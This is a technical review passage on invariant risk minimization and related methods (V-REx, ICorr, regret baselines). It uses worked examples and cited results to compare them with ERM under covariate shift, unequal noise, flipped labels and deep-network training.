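*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, under conditions on the environments, the direct causes of Y are the unique smallest invariant set. Larger sets can also be invariant, and the method accepted them in simulations with eight variables and 1,000 examples. IRM minimizes risk, so it may choose one of the larger sets. Examples in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) have only two features, yet two environments leave two invariant sets, and a third environment is needed to decide between them.

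*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives three conditions that together make the right set of predictors identifiable. Omitting a stable predictor must break invariance, adding a spurious one must make the association vary across environments, and spurious predictors must not be able to compensate exactly for an omitted stable one. A user can't fully check these conditions without already knowing which predictors are stable.

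With limited data, the size of the differences between environments also matters. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analyze how well any method can recover k stable directions among d in a linear Gaussian model. They measure diversity by γ, here the largest difference between environments in the average of a spurious feature, given the stable ones. When the label drives these shifts, recovery becomes possible once the number of examples per environment is roughly proportional to

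k(d − k)/(E·γ²),

where E is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each, while halving γ quadruples them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

The result also requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction, so many environments are still needed. The differences among the averages of E environments span at most E − 1 directions, so covering all d − k spurious directions takes at least d − k + 1 environments. With a hundred spurious directions, five environments can't satisfy the condition, however much they differ.

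For learning across domains in general, *Rural Readiness* (2026) proves lower bounds on the total number of training examples any learner needs when an adversary chooses the domains. The bounds hold even if a single classifier is perfect in all the training domains and the test domain.

*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) proposes a rule for ERM in which the number of examples needed per domain falls as the number of domains rises. The proof is wrong because it assumes that one classifier trained on all the domains has an average training loss no higher than classifiers trained separately for each domain. If two domains contain the same inputs with opposite labels, separate classifiers can be perfect, but any shared classifier is wrong half the time.

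Even with enough environments and examples, the problem may still be computationally infeasible. Zhou and colleagues construct cases with two environments and one shortcut feature in which an exhaustive search finds the stable direction from a moderate number of examples. They show that no efficient algorithm can do the same if a related problem, finding a sparse predictive direction, is as hard as they assume. The difficulty comes from finding the stable signal among many irrelevant inputs, so it would remain without the shortcut.

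## Covariate shift: when only the inputs change

Under covariate shift, P(X) differs between environments but P(Y | X) stays the same. Whether IRM helps then depends on whether the model can represent this fixed relationship and whether a spurious correlation changes at the same time.

### When the model can fit the relationship

Suppose the model can represent m(x) = E[Y given X = x]. Under squared error, m gives the best prediction for every input, so it has the lowest possible risk in every environment, however often each input occurs there. Using the whole input as the representation therefore satisfies the IRM constraint, and m is the IRM solution. It is also the ERM solution, because a predictor that is best in each environment is also best on the pooled data.

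At m, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is E[m(X)² − m(X)Y], which is zero in every environment because the mean of Y at each input is m(X). So m minimizes both the risk and the penalty, and with unlimited data IRMv1 selects it whatever the penalty weight λ.

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, argue that every predictor is invariant under covariate shift, so we shouldn't expect IRM to improve on ERM. Their conclusion holds in this case, but some predictors are not invariant. For example, the proportion of cows among dark pictures can change with the number of pictures taken at dusk. When it does, IRM's constraint rejects a representation that records only how dark a picture is. But ERM wouldn't choose a predictor based on that representation either if it can fit m.

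Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this limitation in a dialogue between two fictional students at the end of their paper. The students reason that when people label pictures by looking at them, the labels depend on the pixels in much the same way everywhere, so ERM has a good chance of success. They expect invariance to help more when the label doesn't come from the input, as when the input is an X-ray and the target is a biopsy result. They also warn that if the environments contain entirely different inputs, nothing guarantees good predictions outside the inputs seen in training. A simple final predictor, such as a linear one, may still extend to new inputs, but expecting it to do so is an assumption about the world.

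### How much data each method needs

Two methods with the same solution could still need different amounts of data to find it. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, calculate how many examples are enough for each. They assume squared error, a finite list of M candidate models that includes m, and environments that all cover the full range of inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's risk is within ν of the best possible if the number of examples exceeds

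- for ERM: (8L²/ν²)·log(2M/δ)
- for IRM: the larger of (8L²/ν²)·log(4M/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2/δ).

Here L bounds the loss, L′ bounds the loss's derivative with respect to the dummy multiplier w, and ε is the largest penalty this version of IRM allows. The second IRM term ensures that sampling error doesn't make m itself appear to violate the constraint.

With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the first IRM term is only 4% larger than the ERM requirement. The second term doesn't depend on M, so Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the two methods need similar amounts of data when the list of candidates is long. This conclusion also requires that ε not be too small. If L = L′ = 1 and ε = ν, the first IRM term is about 146/ν², which is larger than the second, at about 59/ν². Halving ε raises the second term to about 236/ν², and it then sets the requirement. Both formulas give sufficient numbers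 of examples, so either method may succeed with fewer.

To test the prediction, they made a version of Colored MNIST with covariate shift. They added no noise to the digit labels, assigned colors at random, and then kept or discarded examples so that color agreed with the label as often as in the original task. The digit now determines the label completely, so P(Y given X) doesn't change. The table gives the error rates in the test environment.

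| Training examples | Covariate shift: ERM | Covariate shift: IRM | Original task: ERM | Original task: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3% | 42.8% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| 5,000 | 23.9% | 28.9% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| 10,000 | 15.8% | 14.8% | 74.7% | 60.4% |
| 30,000 | 9.9% | 11.2% | 69.9% | 49.6% |
| 60,000 | 8.2% | 9.6% | 72.0% | 32.8% |

Under covariate shift, neither IRM nor ERM is consistently better, and more data helps both. In the original task, more data helps IRM much more than ERM, which still relies on color with 60,000 examples. The first row shows that covariate shift can do harm. With 1,000 examples, the networks can't read the digits reliably and probably rely on color instead, and IRM does little to prevent this.

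Results for linear regression are similar. In a test by Ahuja and colleagues with ten inputs, IRM estimated the true weights slightly better than ERM did with 50 or 200 examples. With 2,000, IRM's error was about twice ERM's (0.035 compared with 0.018). Van Lith (2022) ran a small simulation for a bachelor's thesis, *Can Invariant Risk Minimization resist the temptation of learning spurious correlations?* IRM did better when the noise in Y varied between environments, and ERM did better when it was constant, but all of these errors were below 0.01. When the inputs included an effect of Y and the noise varied, ERM's error was about 0.8.

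Ahuja and colleagues suggest that many standard image benchmarks are close to covariate shift, because their labels come from people looking at the pictures. That would help explain why IRM seldom beats ERM on them.

### When the model is too simple

The equivalence fails if the model can't represent m. Suppose Y = X², and the model is a line through the origin, aX. X is uniform between 0 and 1 in one training environment and between 0 and 2 in the other. P(Y given X) is the same in both, and X is the only cause of Y.

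The best slope in an environment is E[X³]/E[X²]:

- between 0 and 1, (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75
- between 0 and 2, 2/(4/3) = 1.5.

The slopes differ because a line fits the curve poorly, so the best-fitting slope depends on where the inputs lie. With the squared error halved, the derivatives in the IRMv1 penalty are (a/3)(a − 0.75) and (4a/3)(a − 1.5). Both are zero only at a = 0, so the only line that satisfies the constraint predicts zero for every input. With equal amounts of data, ERM minimizes the pooled error, which gives a slope of (1/4 + 2)/(1/3 + 4/3) = 1.35.

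The table gives the mean squared error of several lines in the two training environments and in two new ones.

| Slope | X from 0 to 0.5 (new) | X from 0 to 1 | X from 0 to 2 | X from 0 to 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (IRM) | 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 16.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 7.76 |
| 1.35 (ERM) | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 3.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.70 |

ERM has a lower error than IRM in both training environments, and a much lower one when the range of inputs widens. IRM does better only when all the inputs are small, so predicting zero is nearly right.

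Arjovsky and colleagues' example, with Y = X² and X symmetric around zero, doesn't show this difference because the best slope is zero in every environment, and ERM finds it too. Moving the inputs to one side of zero makes the two methods give different results.

The solution IRMv1 reaches depends on where training starts. Once λ exceeds about 12, its objective is lowest near a = 0, but the summed penalty also has a local minimum at a slope of about 1.43. With a large λ, gradient descent from the ERM solution therefore stops near 1.43, while a run that starts near zero stays near zero. A low λ avoids the problem. So does a better model, such as aX², because its best coefficient is 1 in both environments.

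In this example, the penalty comes from the model's poor fit. Like a spurious correlation, the poor fit makes the best multiplier differ between environments. A large penalty on real data is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on a spurious feature.

### V-REx and why it reacts to the inputs

V-REx, the method that Krueger and colleagues propose, compares the risks themselves:

minimize Σ R_e(f) + λ·Var(R_1, …, R_m),

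where m is now the number of training environments and Var is the variance of their risks. At λ = 0 this is ERM, and as λ grows, the risks must become equal. A given λ doesn't mean the same thing here as in IRMv1, because the penalties measure different things.

The method assumes that differences between the training environments may grow at test time. In the two-bit model, the ERM predictor's loss rises linearly as color becomes less reliable, so extending the line through the two training environments gives its high loss at test. If a predictor's loss is equal in both training environments, the line is flat and the loss is the same at test. Krueger and colleagues also tried minimizing the worst extrapolated risk directly, but found the variance penalty simpler, more stable and more effective.

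V-REx is sensitive to changes in P(X) because each environment's risk is an average over its inputs. Under covariate shift, the expected loss for each input is the same in every environment, so the risks differ only because some inputs are more common in one environment than another. To equalize the risks, the model has to reduce its loss on the inputs that raise one environment's risk, or increase it on others. IRM's constraint doesn't push a flexible model to do this, since it depends on the best prediction for each feature value and not on how often that value occurs.

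In the example with the lines, the two risks are equal at slopes of 1.5 and 2. The risk is lower at 1.5, so V-REx with a very large λ selects that slope. Compared with ERM, this lowers the error from 0.23 to 0.20 in the wider training environment and from 3.44 to 2.70 when X extends to 3. But it raises the error in the narrower environment from 0.13 to 0.20, which is no better than predicting zero. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx can force a model to make equally bad predictions everywhere, and this is especially a problem when some environments are noisier than others.

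A shift in the inputs doesn't always distinguish IRMv1 from V-REx. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) considers a linear task in which Y depends on X1, while X2 is irrelevant and its distribution changes between environments. It shows that using X1 with the correct weight and ignoring X2 minimizes both penalties. Neither penalty alone identifies this solution, because predicting zero also has no IRMv1 penalty and any multiple of X1 has no V-REx penalty. Both methods need the risk term to find the right weight, and ERM finds it without a penalty.

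### When a spurious correlation changes too

In practice, covariate shift can occur together with a changing spurious correlation. IRM can then fail for the same reason as in the camera-name example. The more the inputs differ between environments, the fewer feature values the environments share, and IRM's constraint has an effect only at shared values.

An extreme version of the two-bit model shows the problem. Keep α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, and add a third bit that reveals the training environment, as a different shade of red and green in each environment would. No complete input now occurs in both environments. A model that uses all three bits can make the best prediction for each environment separately, which satisfies the constraint. The losses, using half the squared error, are as follows:

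| Predictor | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of all three bits | 0.161 | 0.264 | 0.424 |
| Same, but made worse at β = 0.1 | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.527 |
| Digit only | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.750 |

IRM and ERM both select the first predictor. This predictor's output always has the same sign as the color, so it would be right only 10% of the time if the color were wrong 90% of the time at test. V-REx penalizes it because its losses are unequal across environments, and the digit-only predictor has a lower V-REx objective once λ exceeds about 123. But the second predictor has equal losses and a lower total loss than the digit-only one, and it can still follow the color. So V-REx doesn't guarantee the right solution either when the environments share no inputs.

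Krueger and colleagues tested less extreme cases with three variants of Colored MNIST. In each, the reliability of color still differs between the training environments, and a number p controls how much the inputs differ as well:

- **Class imbalance:** p sets the proportion of digits from 0 to 4. This also changes the proportions of the labels, so it isn't purely a shift in the inputs.
- **Digit imbalance:** p sets the proportion of the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7, after removing 0 and 5.
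- **Color imbalance:** there are two versions of red and two of green, and p sets how often the first version of each appears.

At p = 0, the training environments share no values of the affected feature. V-REx was clearly more accurate than IRM in all three variants for p between 0 and 0.5. The comparison used the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had published for IRM, with three runs at each level of p.

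Those settings might have suited V-REx better once the data had changed. Krueger and colleagues therefore drew 340 random combinations of settings for each level of imbalance, varying the network's width, the learning rate, the penalty weight and the length of training, among other things. They counted how often each method exceeded 50% accuracy at test. At strong imbalance, the results were:

| Variant | p | IRM | V-REx |
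|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 0.1 | 0% | 4.4% |
| Digit imbalance | 0.1 | 0% | 23.7% |
| Color imbalance | 0.2 | 0% | 2.0% |

The differences are unlikely to be luck. Even the 2.0% amounts to about seven successes against none. If both methods were equally likely to succeed, V-REx would get all seven only about once in 128 times. But V-REx also failed with most settings, including about 98% of them under color imbalance. The threshold for success was low, since a model that reads the digits perfectly is right 75% of the time. Someone without test data would have no direct way to recognize the few settings that worked.

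The advantage also depends on the level of imbalance. For p above 0.5, IRM succeeded in more settings than V-REx. To count as a success, a setting also had to give higher accuracy in training than at test, because higher test accuracy usually meant that the network had learned a rule such as "the opposite of the color". Networks trained with V-REx learned such rules more often.

Krueger and colleagues also found that V-REx outperformed both IRM and ERM over ten runs in two simulated robot-control tasks, where an agent's behavior changes the inputs it sees. They added noise to the robot's state but also gave the agent a noise-free copy of part of it, multiplied by 1 and 2 in the training environments and by 3 at test. This scaling made the copy informative but unreliable. They had tuned the penalty on a different task, so they didn't use these tasks' test results to choose the settings.

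All of these comparisons come from the developers of V-REx, but an earlier experiment by another group supports the finding about IRM. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, trained IRM on Colored MNIST with different proportions of low and high digits in the two environments. They concluded that IRM could no longer learn a useful representation when the environments' features were completely misaligned. More data narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

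On standard Colored MNIST, without the added shift, IRMv1 and V-REx have almost the same accuracy. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* measured average accuracy over a range of test environments and found 67.1% for IRMv1 and 67.4% for V-REx with the original large batches, and 68.3% and 68.4% with small batches.

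## Unequal difficulty: when some environments are noisier

Environments differ in difficulty when even the best possible predictor makes larger errors in some than in others. For example, one hospital's measurements may be less precise than another's. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that unequal difficulty is a weakness of V-REx and that IRM handles it better. This advantage holds for zero-mean noise in a numerical target, but flipped class labels and noisy inputs cause problems for IRM.

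### Noise in a numerical target

Suppose that Y = m(Φ(X)) + N, where the noise N averages zero for every value of Φ(X) and only its variance differs between environments. The average of Y given Φ(X) is then m(Φ(X)) in every environment, so m satisfies IRM's constraint. Its IRMv1 penalty is also zero. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative of the risk with respect to a scale factor on m, taken at 1, is E[m(m − Y)] = −E[mN] = 0, however large the noise. In Example 1, the rule "predict X1" has risks of 10 and 20, but no rescaling would lower either.

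V-REx compares the risks themselves, so it penalizes this rule. Krueger and colleagues work out the consequences in a model like Example 1, except that each variance can change separately. If both causal effects have strength 1, the squared error of aX1 + bX2 is

(1 − a − b)²·σ₁² + (1 − b)²·σ_Y² + b²·σ₂²,

where σ₁² is the variance of X1, σ_Y² the variance of the noise in Y, and σ₂² the variance of the noise in X2. If only one of these variances changes, the risks are equal only when the factor in front of it is zero.

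| What changes | Equal risks require | Best predictor with equal risks |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in X2 | b = 0 | X1 |
| Noise in Y | b = 1 | X2 |
| Variance of X1 | a + b = 1 | Ordinary regression on both |

So V-REx uses the cause of Y when the noise in X2 changes across environments, but uses the effect of Y when the noise in Y changes. In Example 1, the variance of X1 and the noise in Y change together, and the only predictor with equal risks across environments is X2, which gives X1 no weight. ERM does slightly better, giving X1 a weight of 1/16.

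Krueger and colleagues also repeated the simulations from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, with ten causes and ten effects of Y. The noise settings have opposite names in the two papers, so the table describes them in words. It shows the mean squared error of the estimated weights over seven trials, in the version where the model receives every variable directly. The last column is for V-REx with the variance of Y subtracted from each environment's risk.

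| Noise that varies | Weights on | IRM | V-REx | V-REx, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the effects of Y | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.82 |
| In the effects of Y | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.42 |
| In Y | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.77 |
| In Y | Effects | 0.10 | 19.2 | 1.04 |

When the noise in Y varies, V-REx's error on the effects is almost 200 times IRM's. Its error on the causes is much smaller. The scalar model doesn't predict this, because V-REx drops the cause entirely in that model. When the inputs are mixtures of the variables, V-REx's error on the causes is also large, at 7.8 compared with 0.04 for IRM.

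Krueger and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that the mechanism producing Y, including its noise, stays fixed across environments. But they note that unequal noise arises naturally in their robot-control tasks, where V-REx still did better than IRM. The weakness matters most when the noise in Y differs a lot between environments and the inputs include effects of Y.

Unequal noise never makes the causal rule violate IRM's constraint, but it may not rule out other predictors, which limits IRM's advantage. In the scalar model, suppose X1 has variance 10 and the noise in X2 has variance 1 in both environments, while the noise in Y has variance 10 in one and 20 in the other. The feature X2 − 0.113·X1 then predicts Y with a best coefficient of 1 and a squared error of 1.13 in both environments. IRM therefore selects it over X1, whose errors are 10 and 20. More environments of this kind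 wouldn't help, because the coefficient stays at 1 for any amount of noise in Y. Example 1 avoids the problem only because the variance of X1 changes as well.

### Baselines and regret

One way to correct V-REx for unequal difficulty is to subtract a baseline from each environment's risk. Krueger and colleagues tried the variance of Y as the baseline. Earlier work in robust optimization had used the same baseline to maximize the smallest amount of variance explained in any environment. As the table shows, when the noise in Y varied, subtracting it reduced the error on the effects from 19.2 to 1.04 but raised the error on the causes from 0.04 to 0.77. It also spoiled the results in the setting that V-REx had handled well.

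Example 1 suggests a reason. The variance of Y is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other, but only half of that variance is noise. Subtracting the full variance from the risk gives the rule "predict X1" adjusted risks of −10 and −20, which are still unequal. Always predicting zero gives an adjusted risk of zero in both environments, so this baseline rewards a useless predictor.

The right baseline in Example 1 is the variance of the noise alone, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. V-REx with a large λ then selects "predict X1". But to set this baseline, a user must know how much of the variation in Y the causes leave unexplained, which is hard to know before finding the causes.

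Another option is to estimate the baseline from data. A predictor's regret in an environment is its risk there minus the lowest risk that any model of the same kind can reach. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, minimize the largest regret instead of the largest risk. In their example with two candidate models and two distributions, one without noise and one with a lot, minimizing the largest risk concentrates on the noisy distribution and gives a worst regret of 0.21, while their method achieves 0.03. They caution that the low-regret model isn't better in every distribution, and that users should sometimes prefer a smaller worst-case risk.

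Their method computes the baselines by first training a separate model on each distribution and recording its loss. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) proposes an alternative that adapts to unknown noise levels. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) considers a setting with unlabeled data from the target domain. Regret-based training becomes NP-hard in this setting if the user adds general convex constraints that express prior knowledge about the target, so the paper's method maximizes a measure of reward instead.

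For squared error, it is easy to see what regret achieves. If m(X) is the average of Y given the whole input, and is the same in every environment, then

R_e(f) − R_e(m) = E[(f(X) − m(X))²].

The noise cancels, leaving only the distance between f and m. This helps when environments differ in their inputs and noise but share the same m.

Using regret doesn't stop a model from relying on a spurious feature, however. In Example 1, X2 is nearly a copy of Y in training, so a model that uses both inputs can reach a risk of 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other. With these risks as baselines, the regrets of "predict X1" are 9.1 and 19.0, and V-REx with a large λ would give X2 a weight of 0.93, about the same as ERM.

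### Flipped labels

Class labels are different, because flipping them at unequal rates across environments changes the average label that IRM requires to be constant. With labels of −1 and +1, flipping a fraction q of them at random multiplies the average label for every feature value by 1 − 2q, so flipping a quarter of the labels turns an average of 0.8 into 0.4.

The two-bit model shows how badly this can turn out. Suppose that the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one training environment and 30% in the other (α = 0.1 and 0.3), while the color disagrees 20% of the time in both (β = 0.2). The average labels are then as follows:

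| Inputs | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit is +1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Color is +1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both are +1 | 0.946 | 0.806 |
| Digit is +1, color is −1 | 0.385 | −0.263 |

Only the color has a stable average, so IRM ignores the digit and predicts 0.6·X2. ERM weights the two bits equally, at about 0.44 each, because both are wrong 20% of the time in the pooled data. The next table gives the losses (half the squared error), including in a test environment where the color reverses.

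| Predictor | α = 0.1, β = 0.2 | α = 0.3, β = 0.2 | α = 0.2, β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.170 | 0.300 | 0.689 |
| IRM (color only) | 0.320 | 0.320 | 1.160 |
| Digit only, 0.6·X1 | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.320 |
| Always zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

IRM does much worse than ERM on the test data, with only 10% accuracy. V-REx with a large λ selects the same predictor, since the color-only predictor also has equal risks across the training environments. Both methods are working as designed, because color is the stable feature in the training data. Nothing in those data shows that the digit's error rate changed for a harmless reason, such as careless labeling.

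The IRMv1 penalty can't distinguish the two explanations either. For the predictor 0.6·X1, the derivatives are −0.12 and +0.12, so the penalties add up to 0.029. That is eight times the total penalty of the ERM predictor in the original two-bit example, even though that predictor relied on a color whose reliability changed. In practice, the outcome depends on which relationship varies more. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) found that IRMv1 did better on extended versions of Colored MNIST as the spurious correlation varied more widely between the training environments.

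The result also depends on when the labels are flipped. In Colored MNIST, the color copies the final label, so flipping more labels beforehand weakens only the digit's relation to the label. If annotators make random mistakes after the color is fixed, both relations weaken. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, flipping a quarter of the labels then in one environment halves the digit's average from 0.8 to 0.4 and the color's from 0.6 to 0.3, which leaves the constant zero as the only invariant predictor.

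Random flips below 50% don't change which label is more likely for a given digit, so the best yes-or-no decision is the same in both environments. IRM rejects the digit anyway because it compares average labels. If the flips are random and each environment's flipping rate q is known, dividing each label by 1 − 2q restores the original averages under squared error. If the rates are unknown, the usual option is a moderate λ that tolerates small differences. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) shows that label noise also harms ERM, by worsening the effect of spurious correlations when samples are finite.

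### Noise in the inputs

Noise in the inputs can also break invariance, even when the underlying relationship is stable. If a measurement becomes noisier, the best prediction from it moves towards the average of Y. Two hospitals that diagnose the same disease with different scanners may therefore need different predictors.

*Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) adds Gaussian noise to both inputs of the two-bit model. α is 0.1, and β is 0.2 in one environment and 0.25 in the other. The noise has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01 in the first environment, and mean 0.1 and variance 0.02 in the second. The model is a weighted sum of the two inputs with no constant term. If it uses only the digit, the best weight is 0.8/1.05 = 0.762 in the first environment and 0.8/1.03 = 0.777 in the second.

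This small difference is enough to rule out the digit if the constraint must hold exactly. In the limit of infinite λ, both IRMv1 and V-REx always predict zero, with a loss of 0.50 compared with 0.18 for the digit-based predictor. However, IRMv1 predicts zero only when λ exceeds about 40 million. Over a wide range of smaller values, starting at about 1,000, the noise makes it rely more on color. IRMv1 also fails at α = 0.1 without noise, so the noise causes only part of its failure here.

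Jin and colleagues propose a penalty called ICorr, which replaces the variance of the risks in V-REx with the variance of

E[(f − E[f])·Y].

They call this quantity a correlation, but they don't divide by the standard deviations, so it is a covariance. Independent noise in the inputs doesn't change it. In the two-bit model, a color weight of w₂ contributes w₂(1 − 2β) to the covariance, which differs between the environments unless w₂ is zero. ICorr with a large λ therefore recovers the digit-based predictor.

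They also tested the methods on Colored MNIST with noise in only one of the two training environments. The table gives accuracy on test images without added noise, averaged over 100 runs.

| Noise in the second environment | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | ICorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 67.5% | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| Variance 0.5 | 35.4% | 36.9% | 43.2% | 53.7% |
| Variance 1 | 35.6% | 31.2% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

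With noise of variance 0.5, IRMv1 loses nearly all its advantage over ERM. ICorr does better than the other methods, but its average accuracy is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and it falls below 50% with more noise. All the methods used settings chosen for the original task, so the comparison doesn't show how well IRMv1 or V-REx would do after retuning.

ICorr's guarantee assumes that the stable features, before the noise is added, have the same distribution in every environment, which isn't true in Example 1. There, the covariance between X1 and Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so ICorr penalizes the causal rule. The only weighted sums of X1 and X2 with equal covariances are multiples of X2 − 2X1, which is independent of Y, so with a large λ ICorr predicts zero. ICorr doesn't solve the problem of unequal label flips either, since the digit's covariance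 with the label would be 0.8 in one environment and 0.4 in the other.

### When an invariant predictor's loss varies

An environment can also become harder without any change in noise. In the earlier example from Kamath and colleagues, IRM selects between the invariant predictors 0.3A and 0.3B. The loss of 0.3A is 0.47 in every environment. The loss of 0.3B is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where 1/3 + 2θ is the probability that B is 0 and therefore uninformative, so it varies across environments even though the distribution of Y given B stays the same.

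If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects 0.3B, which has the higher loss wherever θ is positive. IRM makes this wrong choice because it ranks the invariant predictors by their training loss. The training environments don't cause the mistake, since almost any two of them are enough to identify all the invariant predictors.

With θ = −0.1 and −0.05, the losses of 0.3B are 0.461 and 0.466, while those of 0.3A are equal. V-REx therefore scores 0.3A better than 0.3B once λ exceeds about 2,700. Penalizing unequal risks helps in this example, whereas in Example 1 it leads V-REx to use the effect of Y. The difference is that the extra noise in Example 1 affects the causal rule's risk without making another invariant predictor better. Kamath and colleagues accept unequal losses in such cases, provided the same invariant predictor is best in every environment.

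A stronger constraint would require the features and the label to have the same joint distribution in every environment. This would exclude 0.3B and make the loss of any remaining predictor the same across environments. But no predictor can satisfy it if the proportions of the labels differ between environments, and Kamath and colleagues consider it too strict for some problems. The appropriate requirement depends on what the user knows about the environments where the model will be used.

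### Noisier gradients

Noise in the target makes the IRMv1 penalty harder to estimate, even when it leaves the exact penalty unchanged. For half the squared error, each example contributes f(f − Y) to the derivative. At the invariant predictor m, this equals −mN, where N is the noise. This term has mean zero and, if the noise is independent of the features, variance E[m²]Var(N). Doubling the noise variance therefore doubles the number of examples needed for the same precision.

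In Example 1, the single-example derivative for the rule "predict X1" has a variance of 100 in the first environment and 400 in the second, where both X1 and the noise vary more. Squaring the average derivative over a batch of 100 examples would give this rule an average penalty of 1 + 4 = 5, although its true penalty is zero. The ERM predictor's errors are much smaller, so its derivatives are less noisy. Its true penalty is 0.17, and the same calculation gives an average of 0.72. The simple estimate would therefore wrongly penalize "predict X1" more than the ERM predictor, and a larger λ would increase the effect of this error.

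The two-batch estimator that Arjovsky and colleagues use is correct on average, but individual estimates are still noisy. With batches of 100 examples split in half, the estimated penalty of "predict X1" has a standard deviation of 2 in the first environment and 8 in the second, both far larger than the difference of 0.17 that the penalty is supposed to detect. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.17 would take about 1,200 examples per batch in the first environment and about 4,700 in the second.

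## Training deep networks with the penalty

IRMv1 only adds a term to the training loss, so it works with any network and any differentiable loss. This made invariance practical for deep learning. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes IRM as the first method for invariant prediction that is compatible with modern deep learning. Researchers still use IRMv1 as a baseline, for example in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), which trains image classifiers using visual explanations.

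The penalty is easy to add but hard to train with. It is zero for a model that always outputs zero and close to zero for one that has memorized its training data. A network starts out with outputs near zero and, with enough training, can come close to memorizing the data, so the result depends heavily on when the penalty takes effect.

### A penalty from the first step

A version of the two-bit model that uses only the digit shows what happens when the penalty acts too early. Let the prediction be a·X1, with α = 0.25 as in Colored MNIST. With half the squared error, the loss is 0.5 − 0.5a + 0.5a² and the penalty is (a² − 0.5a)². The loss is lowest at a = 0.5. The penalty is zero there and at a = 0, and positive in between.

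Setting the derivative of the IRMv1 objective to zero gives a = 0.5 and, once λ exceeds 16, two more solutions:

a = (1 ± √(1 − 16/λ))/8.

The penalized objective has a local minimum at a weight of about 1/λ and a barrier that peaks near 0.25. With λ = 10,000, gradient descent from any weight below about 0.25 ends at 0.0001, which makes the output practically constant. From any higher weight, it ends at 0.5. Training first without the penalty moves the weight past the barrier.

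Wang and colleagues explained that a finite λ shrinks the weight on a shortcut without reducing it to zero. Here, the weight on the digit stops just above zero for the same reason.

Real networks collapse in a similar way. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 on Colored MNIST in both training and testing, the same as a model that gives every label a probability of 50%, even though the penalty applied only in the later phase of training. Average accuracy was still 73% in training and 23% in testing. The outputs were close to zero, but their signs tended to follow color.

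*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) tested nine methods for out-of-distribution generalization on Colored MNIST, including IRMv1, V-REx and CLOvE. All nine failed when training started from random weights, at each of five penalty strengths. IRMv1 reached 54.0% test accuracy this way, compared with 68.9% when training began with ERM.

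### A penalty after memorization

Waiting too long causes the opposite problem. A large network can fit every training label, including the quarter that Colored MNIST flips at random. Suppose it classifies every training example correctly by the same margin m, so its output is +m for label 1 and −m for label 0. With logistic loss, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is then −m/(1 + e^m), which gives the following values:

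| Margin m | Loss | Penalty | Penalty × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant output) | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.28 | 0.245 | 0.078 | 775 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 |

At a margin of 10, the penalty is almost zero, whatever features the network uses to tell the examples apart. Increasing λ doesn't solve this. With λ = 10,000, the objective for the memorizing network is about 0.002 in each environment, while a model that relies only on the digit and is right 75% of the time has a loss of 0.56. On the training set, the IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for memorization than for the invariant predictor.

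In an appendix to their V-REx paper, Krueger and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST with plain ERM and tracked the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties without including either in the loss. With enough training, ERM minimized both. Once every training loss is near zero, the risks can hardly differ between environments, so the V-REx penalty is near zero too. A low penalty late in training is therefore weak evidence of invariance unless the penalty is also low on data the network hasn't trained on.

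The penalty does discourage memorization somewhat while it is happening. Suppose the invariant predictor for Colored MNIST under logistic loss, whose outputs are ±1.10, memorizes a tenth of the flipped labels in each environment without changing the size of its outputs. Its loss falls by 0.027. But it is now right 77.5% of the time, which makes it underconfident, and the penalty adds about 7.5 to the objective at λ = 10,000. The network can avoid this increase by raising its outputs to ±1.24 as it memorizes. If its confidence always matches its accuracy, it can go from 75% to 100% training accuracy without any penalty.

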